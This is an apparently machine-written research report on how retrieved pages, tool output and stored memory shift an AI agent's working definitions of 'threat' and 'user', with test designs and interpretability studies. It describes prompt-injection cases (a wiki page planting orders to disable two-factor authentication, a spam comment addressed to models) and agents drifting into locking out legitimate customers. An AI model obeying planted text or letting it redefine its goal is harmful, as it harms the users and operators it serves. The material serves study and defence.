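# How retrieved content changes what an AI agent counts as a user, a threat or an adversary

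## How an agent reads, remembers and applies the words in its goal

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web or running a command, and reading what comes back. People usually state the goal in ordinary language. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, or a company might ask a security agent to keep its customers safe. People seldom define the categories of people, events or results that they mention in these goals. The agent has to work out which cases the words cover while reading web pages, logs, messages and stored notes, many of which nobody has checked.

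A company that runs an online service might tell an agent to "block threats to our users' accounts". The agent can read the sign-in log, search the web for security news, read customers' messages to the support desk, lock accounts and block network addresses. The instruction defines neither "threats" nor "users". The agent's response to the next unusual sign-in therefore depends on what it counts as a threat and whom it counts as a user, which depends partly on how text reaches it.

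### The model, its context and the loop

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's parameters, which stay fixed in ordinary use, so anything specific to a task has to reach the model as text. Engineers use the word "context" for all the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the consequence in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*: "If you edit the string, you edit the model's reality."

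An agent runs a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the person or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

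In the account-protection case, the model might first request the last hour of sign-ins. The harness appends several hundred lines of log. One network address recurs, so the model requests a web search for it, and the harness appends an article. Then the model requests a lock on an account. By this point the context contains the six-word instruction and thousands of words that the person who gave the instruction has never read.

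Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, write the same process as three formulas. At step t the harness builds the context, cₜ = φ(τₜ, ρ), where τₜ is the original task followed by every action and result so far, and ρ is whatever persists between tasks, such as stored memory and installed add-ons. The model samples an output from a probability distribution that depends on that context, yₜ ~ M(· | cₜ). The harness then turns the output into an action, aₜ = ψ(yₜ, τₜ, ρ). The model M and the original task stay the same while the rest of the context grows. If the model judges the same sign-in harmless at step 2 and hostile at step 40, the cause is either random sampling or something that entered the context in between.

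An agent's context has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation approaches this limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. This is called compaction, and Codex does it automatically past a set threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises the history. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool results. A conclusion can therefore stay in the context after the evidence for it is gone. For example, an agent that has labelled an address hostile may keep the label but lose the log lines that prompted it.

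### How outside text gets in

Text from outside the instruction arrives through search, through the output of other tools, and through memory.

Applications used to search a collection of documents before the model ran and put the best matches into its context. Agents now do much of the searching themselves, keeping file paths, links and saved queries and loading the material when they need it. Claude Code combines the two methods by loading certain instruction files at the start and searching the file system as it works. An agent that chooses what to read bases that choice on its current understanding of the task. If the security agent already takes "threat" to include any sign-in through an anonymising service, it will search for articles about such services, and those articles will supply its next examples of threats.

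Tool output is whatever a program returns, such as a log, an email or the contents of a file. Strangers write much of it. Anyone can send a message to a support desk, and a sign-in log may record a device name that the visitor's own software supplied. Other agents also write some of it. Anthropic's engineers describe systems in which a subordinate agent reads tens of thousands of tokens and returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If the summary includes the line "twelve hostile sign-ins", the lead agent receives that classification with little of the information it would need to classify the sign-ins itself.

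Memory is text that the agent, or a person, stores in one session for use in another. A new Claude Code session begins with an empty context window, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two things that carry information between sessions: instruction files that people write, and notes that the agent writes from corrections and preferences. Anthropic also sells developers a separate memory tool. Anthropic says that when this tool is on, the model checks its memory directory before it starts a task and saves what it learns as files. When Anthropic set Claude to play Pokémon, the model kept tallies across thousands of game steps and continued from its own notes after its context was cleared.

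Several agents can share one memory store, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, so one agent may read what another wrote. Stored text can also gain authority. Researchers at Cisco found that the version of Claude Code they tested loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files directly into the system prompt, the foundational instructions at the start of the context. If an agent saved a remark from a web page in those lines, the remark could later appear among its instructions.

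Unvetted content here means text that reaches the agent by any of these routes and that nobody with authority over the task has checked. It need not be false or hostile, and most of it is ordinary, such as a competent article, an accurate log or a sensible note from last week.

### Role tags, principals and prompt injection

Developers use role tags to mark where each part of the context came from. Ye and his co-authors trace these tags to a workaround for models that merely continued the text they were given. In 2020 a model given a simple sum might respond with another sum, so people laid out their prompts as a dialogue with a label for each speaker. With ChatGPT in 2022, the labels became special markers that software inserts and users cannot type. A tag for tool results came later, and agents now receive nearly everything from outside through it. The model is supposed to treat text under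 the user tag as a request to follow, text under the reasoning tag as its own thinking, and text under the tool tag as data from the world, with no authority to give orders.

The model nevertheless receives what Ye and colleagues call "a single, continuous stream of text", not the separate speech bubbles that a chat window shows. The tags are tokens like any others in that stream. Models learn in training to treat text according to its tags, but they sometimes misidentify its source.

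The tags reflect a view about who is entitled to direct the agent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Askell and Carlsmith largely wrote, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who converse with it. Other people's interests may matter, but the model does not take orders from them. Search results, documents and tool results do not count as principals, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

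OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of intended model behaviour, similarly ranks instructions by source, from root rules down through system, developer and user messages to default guidelines (OpenAI, 2025). Tool outputs, quoted passages and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates it. Such delegation is common. For example, a person who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file.

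"User" has two meanings in the account-protection case. The security employee who types the instruction is a user in the sense of the role tag. The "users" in the instruction are the company's customers, most of whom will never address the agent. When a customer writes to the support desk, the message reaches the agent as tool output and has no authority.

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads to steer what the agent does. Ruan and his co-authors separate the direct form, in which the attacker writes the task, from the indirect form, in which an honest person sets the task and the attacker controls a page, email or file that the agent consults. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that the technique "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". OpenAI gives an example close to the account-protection case. A person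 asks the assistant to apply the security procedures on an internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to the page to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask.

In a second example from the Model Spec, the developer asks the model whether a comment on a blog post is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models saying that it is extremely relevant and definitely not spam. The right answer is still that it is spam. The injected text is meant to determine how the model applies a word in its task, rather than to obtain a password or a transfer.

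### Where the boundaries of a word come from

"Spam", "threat" and "user" are goal concepts in these tasks. A goal concept is a category that an agent's task names or implies, together with the rule the agent actually uses to decide what belongs in it. For the security agent, each word has two definitions that are easy to defend but lead to opposite actions.

| Word | Boundary in use | Event | Action |
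|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The people who opened the accounts | A bookkeeping program signs in at night with a password that a customer gave it | The agent cuts the program off |
| Users | Account holders and anyone or anything they have let in | The same sign-in | The agent leaves the program alone |
| Threats | Attempts to enter an account without permission | A customer signs in from a country new to her, with the right password and security code | The agent lets her in |
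| Threats | Any sign-in that departs from the account's usual pattern | The same sign-in | The agent locks the account until she proves who she is |

A company that forbids customers to share passwords would want the first rule for "users", and one that sells to small businesses with accountants would want the second. The wider rule for "threats" catches a thief who has stolen both the password and the code, but it locks out customers who are travelling. The definition of "users" also affects what counts as a threat. If the bookkeeping program is not a user and has no permission of its own, its sign-in is a threat even under the narrow rule.

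The company could write all this down, and a careful one would write some of it, but nobody can list every case. Anthropic's engineers recommend giving a few well-chosen examples instead of a long list of exceptions, but they also warn against vague instructions, whose writers wrongly assume that the agent shares their context. Companies expect the agent to work out the rest. OpenAI says its chain of command also covers underspecified instructions, particularly where an agent has to fill in details on its own. Askell and Carlsmith want the agent to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask the person when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also count needless checking as a fault, and an agent that handles thousands of sign-ins a day cannot ask about each one.

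OpenAI proposes that the agent and user agree on a written scope for longer tasks, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. These fields limit what the agent may do, but they don't define the words in the goal unless someone adds a definition in the space for additional details.

So the agent draws its boundaries from the ordinary meanings it absorbed in training, whatever its instructions add, and what it has just read. Only the last of these changes from hour to hour. Suppose that on Monday the agent works with the narrow rule for threats, and the travelling customer gets in. On Tuesday it reads several articles about stolen accounts, all of which describe an unfamiliar location as the sign of an attack, and it saves a note to that effect. On Thursday she signs in again from the same hotel, with the same password and a valid code, and the agent locks her out,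 even though its instructions are the same as on Monday.

Nothing in those articles was a command, so the rule that instructions in outside text count only as information does not apply. The agent did treat the articles as information, as its makers ask. OpenAI has a stricter and more relevant rule that the model should not let lower-ranking content influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. But in the same document, OpenAI also asks the model to interpret instructions in light of context and background knowledge, and a security agent needs to learn from security news to do its job well. It is hard to tell when reading has helped the agent apply the company's word and when it has replaced the word's meaning, which this report calls concept shift. How much can unchecked text change what a goal covers while its wording stays the same, and what would keep the goal's meaning as the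 company intended?

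## When a definition has changed, and when something else has

On Thursday the security agent locked out a customer who had done nothing that day that she hadn't also done on Monday. The articles it read in between could have changed what it counts as a threat. They could also have changed its estimate of how often thieves sign in from hotels, or how much weight it gives security over convenience. If one of the articles had contained a hidden order, the agent could have been following that order. The company would need a different fix for each cause, even though the customer would see the same locked account.

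### The definition

Concept shift is a change in how an agent sorts the same cases while the facts of those cases stay fixed. A language model samples its output, so for any case x the agent has a probability of giving each label, not one settled answer. Concept shift has occurred on x when

p(label | x, no reading) ≠ p(label | x, reading)

and the reading carries no information about what happened in x. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use nearly the same notation for what they call a belief shift, which is any move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c) once the model has accumulated a context c. They do not require the facts to stay fixed. Without that condition, the inequality also holds whenever an agent learns something useful.

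The agent's judgement has two parts that can move separately. Let f stand for a full account of what may have happened, for example that the customer signed in from a hotel, or that a thief did. Then, summing over every possible f,

p(threat | x, c) = Σ p(f | x, c) × p(threat | f, c).

Suppose the log leaves a 10% chance that a thief made the sign-in (all the numbers in this example are invented). Under the narrow rule, the agent counts a sign-in as a threat only if a thief made it, so it gives the label "threat" with probability 10%. Reading news about thieves might lead the agent to raise the chance of a thief to 40%. The probability of the label would also rise to 40%, but the rule would stay the same. Alternatively, the reading might leave the chance of a thief at 10% but lead the agent to count every sign-in from an unfamiliar place as a threat, whoever made it. The probability of the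 label would then rise to 100%. Only this second change is concept shift. A language model may not calculate this way, but the formula can still be used to design a test. If the record already establishes that the customer herself signed in, the chance of a thief cannot change, so any change in the label has to come from a change in the rule.

Asking the agent to state its definition is a poor substitute for this test, because models do not reliably apply the rules they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on 1,000 health conversations, reversing the criterion for judging the response while keeping the conversation and response fixed. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA.

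A category's name can also affect how a model applies it, even when the definition stays the same. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had a model judge whether later papers had answered a scientific question, then replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word. Agreement with the original labels fell to about 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with more than 0.9 for a plain rerun. A harmless rewording of the prompt had already lowered it to about 0.7, so the names explain only part of the drop. Still, the model never used the code for one of the categories.

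### Four other changes

A new fact changes what the agent believes about a case. The formula above distinguishes this kind of change from concept shift, but the other three kinds need different tests.

Goal drift is a change in what the agent pursues. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tendency to deviate from the original objective over time, as when a trading agent told to cut emissions starts to buy for profit. Such an agent may still sort companies into clean and dirty as before. The security agent would show goal drift if it still judged the travelling customer harmless but locked her account because it now prioritized preventing theft over letting customers in.

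An agent can obey a planted command without changing its criterion. If a model obeyed the note in OpenAI's spam example, its handling of the next advertisement without a note would show whether its idea of spam had changed. Deciding what counts as a planted command is harder. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. The sentence is content to report if a person asks the agent to summarise the document, but a legitimate order if the person asks it to carry out the document's instructions, so nobody can tell which it is from the sentence alone.

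Despite its name, concept drift is a change in the world. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard machine learning definition, under which drift occurs between times t and t+1 when Pₜ(X, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(X, y), where X is the observed features of a case and y is its label. The joint probability splits into P(X) × P(y | X), so the mix of cases can change, or the label that goes with a given kind of case, or both. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical result for people who hunt for coordinated fake content, whose opponents change tactics and whose detectors, built on old examples, fall behind.

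Concept drift means that a detector needs to change, whereas concept shift means that an agent has changed even though nothing in the cases justified the change. The terms are easy to confuse because some authors use "concept shift" as another name for concept drift.

A closer parallel to concept shift occurs in language model training, where the meaning of a grading criterion can change while its text stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this "semantic drift" and proposes measuring it as one minus the correlation between the scores under that criterion at step t and at the start of training, but leaves validation of the measure to future work. Unlike concept shift, which comes from what the agent reads, semantic drift comes from training.

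### Cases near the line

Suppose a security firm reports a new phishing method that tricks customers into handing over both their passwords and their security codes. The agent should now trust a valid code less, because it has learned a new fact about sign-ins in general, though not about any particular customer. For a fraud detector trained last year, this is also concept drift, since records that used to indicate a customer now sometimes indicate a thief. It becomes concept shift if the agent starts treating an unfamiliar location as a threat in itself, regardless of who signed in. The two could be distinguished using records of sign-ins from unfamiliar locations that the customer has confirmed by phone, since an agent that has only learned the new fact would let her in, while one whose criterion has changed would lock her out.

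Suppose a blogger writes that contractors count as users, and an agent starts to protect contractors because of it. This is concept shift, because the agent's criterion for "user" has changed and it has learned no new fact about any contractor's account. Whether the change is legitimate depends on the source, as it does for requests. Chang and colleagues point out that an emailed request for details of a share offering may be proper from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. If the sentence about contractors were on a policy page that the company told the agent to consult, it would be a clarification from a principal.

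If the blogger adds that all AI agents must treat contractors as users, an agent that does so could be obeying the order or showing concept shift, and its labels for contractors won't distinguish the two. Its labels for interns or the bookkeeping program might, because a looser criterion could include them too, while an order about contractors gives the agent no reason to reclassify them.

A shopping agent told to find good value has been weighing quality against price. It then reads a product page on which the manufacturer says that real value means durability, and it buys an expensive, durable kettle. If it now rates that kettle as better value than a cheaper one, the cause is concept shift; if it still rates the cheaper one as better value, the cause is goal drift. But if the page also mentions a ten-year guarantee, the durable kettle might deserve a higher rating even under the old definition.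 To separate these explanations, an investigator would list the guarantee in the record from the start, then ask the agent to rate the kettles for value and, separately, to choose one. A rise in spending alone cannot distinguish between them. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has this limit in its shopping test, because it uses the same measures of spending for redefinitions, claims of authority and outright overrides.

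Someone may post a claim that a named person is an attacker. If an agent believes the claim and blocks her account, it is applying its old criterion to new information about her, even if that information is false. This may harm her as much as a concept shift would, but correcting the record would fix the mistake. The post may also give a reason, for example that she publishes software flaws. If the agent then treats other people who publish flaws as attackers, although nobody has accused them, its criterion has changed as well.

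### De Blanc's ontological crises

In the phishing case, the agent can keep its criterion and update only its facts. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes situations in which an agent cannot do this. The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better states. Its ontology is its picture of which states and objects exist. When the agent replaces its ontology with a more accurate one, its goal may refer to things that the new ontology lacks.

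His example is an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, which are not clearly defined objects in a quantum picture, so the agent cannot evaluate any state or make a plan until it has translated its goal into quantum terms.

De Blanc proposed a way to translate a utility function U from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. He looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and gives each new state the utility of the old state, or mixture of old states, that corresponds to it, so the new utility function is U∘φ. He picks φ, together with a second map from O₀ to O₁, so that the two ontologies' predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will sense match as closely as possible. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution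 is from another.

He tried this with an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched the new right end to the old right end and split the middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The agent should therefore go to the fifth square, as most people would expect. De Blanc allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stop one step short of the end.

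The facts about the corridor do not settle whether the goal meant "the right end" or "the fourth square", because these were the same place in the old picture and the goal did not distinguish them. The company's agent can face the same problem. Suppose every account belonged to a person when the company wrote "protect our users", and the agent now learns that some accounts belong to programs acting for several people at once. It has to decide whether "user" meant an account holder or a person. Either answer adds something to the definition, even though a plain fact prompted the question, so the line between a new fact and a new criterion is not sharp here even in theory.

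De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He also considered defining the goal only by what the agent senses, which avoids translation, but he rejected this because designers care about the world and an agent might tamper with its own signals. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. The designers then have to specify the goal so that it can be matched against structures the agent has yet to learn. Later writers called the problem *ontology identification* and used the example goal "make diamonds", which seems precise but is hard to write as a function.

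These theorists assumed an explicit utility function and a separate translation step, and a language-model agent has neither. It applies a word such as "threat" afresh to each case, and an engineer has no map φ to inspect. De Blanc's agents also face a crisis only when they adopt a model of the world they believe to be more accurate, whereas an agent that reads repetitive articles may change its criterion without learning anything.

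### A test with 200 cases

An investigator can measure concept shift by writing 200 sign-in records that settle every relevant fact, having the agent label them, letting it read, and having it label the same records again. These results are invented for illustration:

| | Threat after reading | Not a threat after reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat before reading | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Not a threat before reading | 16 | 144 | 160 |
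| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The number of threats rose from 40 to 52, but 16 cases entered the category and 4 left it, so 20 labels (10%) changed. If ten cases had entered and ten had left, the count would have stayed the same, and a company that tracked only the number of alerts would have missed all 20 changes.

The records have to stay the same because otherwise a change in the agent looks like a change in the traffic. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this logic to monitor models that grade other systems. It gives the grader the same human-labelled examples at regular intervals, so only a change in the grader can alter its scores on them. The method detected a swap to another version of the grading model in all 60 runs. An agent's supplier may update the model too, so the investigator has to hold the version fixed, or the test will attribute the effects of the update to what the agent read.

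Some labels change even when the agent reads nothing between runs. When Mao reran an identical configuration at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, 3% to 7% of the labels still differed. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), models sorted software tests into reliable and unreliable ones, and 0% to 25% of the labels differed between repeated runs. The investigator therefore repeats the first labelling without the reading and subtracts the share of labels that change from the share that changed after reading. If 20 of the 200 labels (10%) changed after reading and 8 (4%) change in the repeat, the reading accounts for roughly 6 of the 10 percentage points. If 50 change in the repeat, the 20 changes after reading are no evidence of concept shift.

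This subtraction works well only for cases on which the agent started out fairly sure. Suppose the agent calls a case a threat with probability p before reading and q after, and each run is independent. Two runs before reading disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while a run before and a run after disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference is (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = ½ whatever q is. An agent that called a case a threat half the time before reading, and always does after, would therefore show no effect. The investigator can fix this by also running the agent twice after reading, and subtracting the average of the disagreement rates within the two pairs. The remainder is (p − q)², which is zero only when reading left the probability unchanged.

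McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) uses it to compare prompts on the same 428 software issues. Here it would compare the 16 cases that entered the category with the 4 that left. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Companies that repeat such checks every week need a stricter method, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Li found that a common rolling test, set at the usual 5% level, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

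Labelling can itself change the labeller's criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift" among people, who revised their standards as they graded a model's answers. An agent that labels 200 records in a row may do something similar. The investigator can avoid this by saving the agent's context and having the agent label each record from a fresh copy. A third group of runs, in which the agent reads the same amount of text about gardening, would show how much of the change comes from the length of the text alone.

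### What researchers have measured so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured an agent's definition of "user", "threat" or "adversary" before and after browsing. Geng and colleagues came closest by asking models the same questions before and after a task. In one part of their study, six models took positions on 51 political questions, such as gun control, and then either read documents of up to 80,000 words or did their own web research. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions after in-depth reading and 10.8% after research.

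These are changes of opinion, and a model can turn against gun control while still using the word "gun" exactly as before. The reading also supplied facts and arguments, which the experiment was not designed to hold fixed. The main results include no repeat run without reading, so ordinary variation may account for part of the 27.2%. *BeliefShift* (2026) compares seven models with and without retrieved documents, but it too scores the consistency of beliefs and opinions. The before-and-after design would need little change to study goal concepts. An investigator would replace the political questions with sign-in records and add the repeat runs.

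## How accumulated text changes meanings inside a model and the answers it gives

Reading changes the calculation inside a model as well as the positions it produces, which are what Geng and colleagues recorded. Researchers can observe some of these internal changes in models whose parameters are public. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and recalculates the list in a series of layers, each of which can bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. The word "apple" has one representation after a recipe and a different one after a report on computer sales, although the model's parameters are the same in both cases. If a word has meaning inside a model, that meaning is in these numbers, so it makes sense to look there for changes in a goal concept whose wording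 stays the same.

### Familiar words on an arbitrary map

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) tested whether text alone can give familiar words new relations to one another. They arranged 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program then took a random walk over the grid, moving each time to a word directly beside, above or below the last one, and recorded each word it reached. Llama-3.1-8B received the string without explanation and had to predict the next word. Knowing ordinary English doesn't help with this task, so the model could learn the grid only from the string.

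The researchers averaged each word's representation over its recent appearances and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot had no clear pattern after a short walk, but after a long one it was a slightly distorted grid, with each word next to its neighbours. In another version, the words were arranged in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" far apart. Their representations were still close together in an early layer, but by layer 26 they lay on nearly opposite sides. The model's predictions improved slowly at first, then much faster once the text passed a certain length, which was greater for larger grids.

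To measure how well the representations matched the map, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which is low when linked words have similar representations. If each word i has a single value xᵢ, the energy is

E(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

with one term for each pair of linked words i and j. For a real representation, one adds up the same sum for all 4,096 numbers. Suppose that three words form a chain, "apple" to "car" to "bird", and have the values 0, 1 and 5. The energy is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 5)² = 1 + 16 = 17. If reading moves "bird" from 5 to 2, the energy falls to 1 + 1 = 2.

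The energy would also fall to zero if all three words took the same value, which would mean the model had learned nothing about the chain. Park and colleagues ruled this out by rescaling the representations to a standard spread, which gave similar though noisier results. In Llama the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. They concluded that the model works out the structure first and then uses it to predict.

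The result was different for the days of the week, which already have an order. The researchers arranged the seven days in a shuffled order on a ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The two main directions in the model's representations still followed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth directions. But with enough text, the model's predictions followed the new order.

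A model has learned "threat" and "user" from millions of sentences that connect them to other words, so they are more like the days of the week than like 16 unrelated nouns. The experiment suggests that a few articles would not erase those connections. It also suggests that the agent's decisions could change anyway, because the model began to answer using the new meaning of "Tuesday" while the old meaning was still the larger part of its representation.

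### Whether the model uses the new map

The plots don't show whether the new arrangement of words causes the correct predictions or only accompanies them. Park and colleagues considered one alternative, that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. With 50 possible words, the accuracy of a perfect copier would follow the probability that a given word has already appeared, which is 1 − (49/50)ˡ after l words and already 64% at l = 50. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which did not fit this curve.

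That comparison excludes only a copier that needs one or two examples. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Arditi argues for a more gradual kind of copying. A model's attention heads move information between positions in the text. Some, called previous-token heads, add information about the preceding word to each word's representation. Others, called induction heads, find earlier appearances of the current word and look up what came next. Together they carry out a rule: if "bird" once followed "apple", predict "bird" after "apple". On a random walk, this rule always gives a legal step.

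Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, and accuracy fell from about 90% to about 40%. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30%, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid still appeared in the plot without the induction heads, so the model could represent the grid and still lose most of its ability to predict.

Copying can also produce the map by accident. On a random walk, a word's predecessor is always one of its neighbours, so previous-token heads repeatedly mix neighbours together. In the three-word chain, adding to each value the average of its neighbours turns 0, 1 and 5 into 1, 3.5 and 6. The energy falls from 17 to 12.5 and "car" now lies halfway between "apple" and "bird", although no step involved learning the chain. Arditi did the same with 16 random lists of numbers and obtained a recognisable grid. Arditi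 acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete, because these heads work from the first word onwards but the grid appears only late in the text.

Later experiments suggest that both accounts are partly right. Ransome (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) ran a replication on the same model and deleted the three directions that held the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no such effect, so the model uses the map for part of its performance. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) alternated stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. Copying alone should have blended the two arrangements, but the model held them in separate sets of directions. When the researchers transplanted late-layer representations from a grid text into a ring text,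 the predictions switched almost entirely to the grid. They concluded that the model uses copying and an inferred structure in parallel.

An agent has to apply concepts in tasks that differ from the text where it met them, and models do this poorly with structures they have only inferred. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the maps in the open models Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They then added examples that paired each word with the word two squares below it and asked the model to complete another pair. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates in plain text, some models got more than 75% right. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, had some success when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. Given the coordinates,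 the Gemini models made almost no mistakes.

For the security agent, whether the text states a rule or only contains a pattern could matter more than the amount of text. If its logs contain many thefts from hotel networks, the agent might learn the pattern but make little use of it when deciding about a customer. Models apply a stated rule much more reliably, such as an article's claim that an unfamiliar location is the mark of an attack. People can also deliberately use context to change meanings, and ICLR Blogposts cites research in which examples placed in the context overrode a word's meaning.

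### A direction for "factual" that reversed

An agent's category "threat" divides cases in two, as "true" divides statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, represents true and false answers over whole conversations. They looked for a direction in the model's representations, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers in them that is high for true answers and low for false ones. Ye and his co-authors use similar measures, called probes, to find out which speaker a model attributes a passage to.

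To find the direction, the researchers collected general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its representation of that word. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a two-way outcome, to 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Because the researchers supplied both answers, the method measures how the model represents each one, regardless of which it would have chosen.

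Their first direction reversed when they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two inverted answers. It may have been tracking the answer that the situation called for, which is usually the true one. So they fitted the direction again with opposite-day examples included, to keep an instruction to invert the answers from reversing it.

They summarised the results as a margin. If φ(q, a) is the score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers, then

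margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

summed over the questions. With invented numbers, a question whose true answer scores 2 and whose false answer scores −3 adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, the same question adds −3. A negative total means that, along this direction, the false answers now look truer than the true ones.

The researchers then had Gemma read two transcripts it had not written as though it had taken part in them. In one, an assistant discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. In both cases the margin on questions about the topic turned negative, while the margin on general questions stayed roughly level. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions, and from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions, counting a denial of conscious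 experience as correct. On general science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%, so a company that tested its agent on general knowledge after such a conversation would have found almost nothing wrong.

Text framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. After an exchange in which the model appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the representations hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved them somewhat more, but much less than the conversation on the same subject did. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related difference in behaviour. Harmful text influenced susceptible models far more as an example of the model's own behaviour than as a document to consult, although several frontier models showed no difference.

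Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The factuality direction swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which would be odd if it reflected what the model believed. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, since a narrator need not agree with the characters. If they are right, the model still has the information that chakras have no such power, but it is playing a speaker who thinks otherwise.

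The rival explanation, which Geng and colleagues favour, is that the text changed what the model believes, at least while it remains in context. Two details in the Gemma experiments support this. The researchers had fitted the direction to withstand an instruction to give false answers, yet the conversations still reversed it. They also added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model reviewed and criticised its earlier statements, but this restored only part of the margin. If the model had simply dropped a role, more of the margin should have returned. Even so, the rapid swings in the scripted argument are hard to explain as changes of belief, and the role-playing account seems to fit these conversations better, though it rests on only a few of them. The researchers also could not show that the reversed direction caused any answer, because they read the representations after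 the answer word.

The two readings predict different responses when an agent is corrected. If a week of crime reports has led the security agent to play a suspicious investigator, an instruction to play another role, such as customer support, should bring back the company's narrow rule for threats. If the reports have changed the agent's beliefs, the change should persist under the new instruction. The agent locks out the travelling customer under either reading, and both would count as concept shift.

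Among the Gemma models, the 27-billion-parameter version changed most, the 12-billion version somewhat less, and the 4-billion version hardly at all, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of long text.

### Political positions after a book

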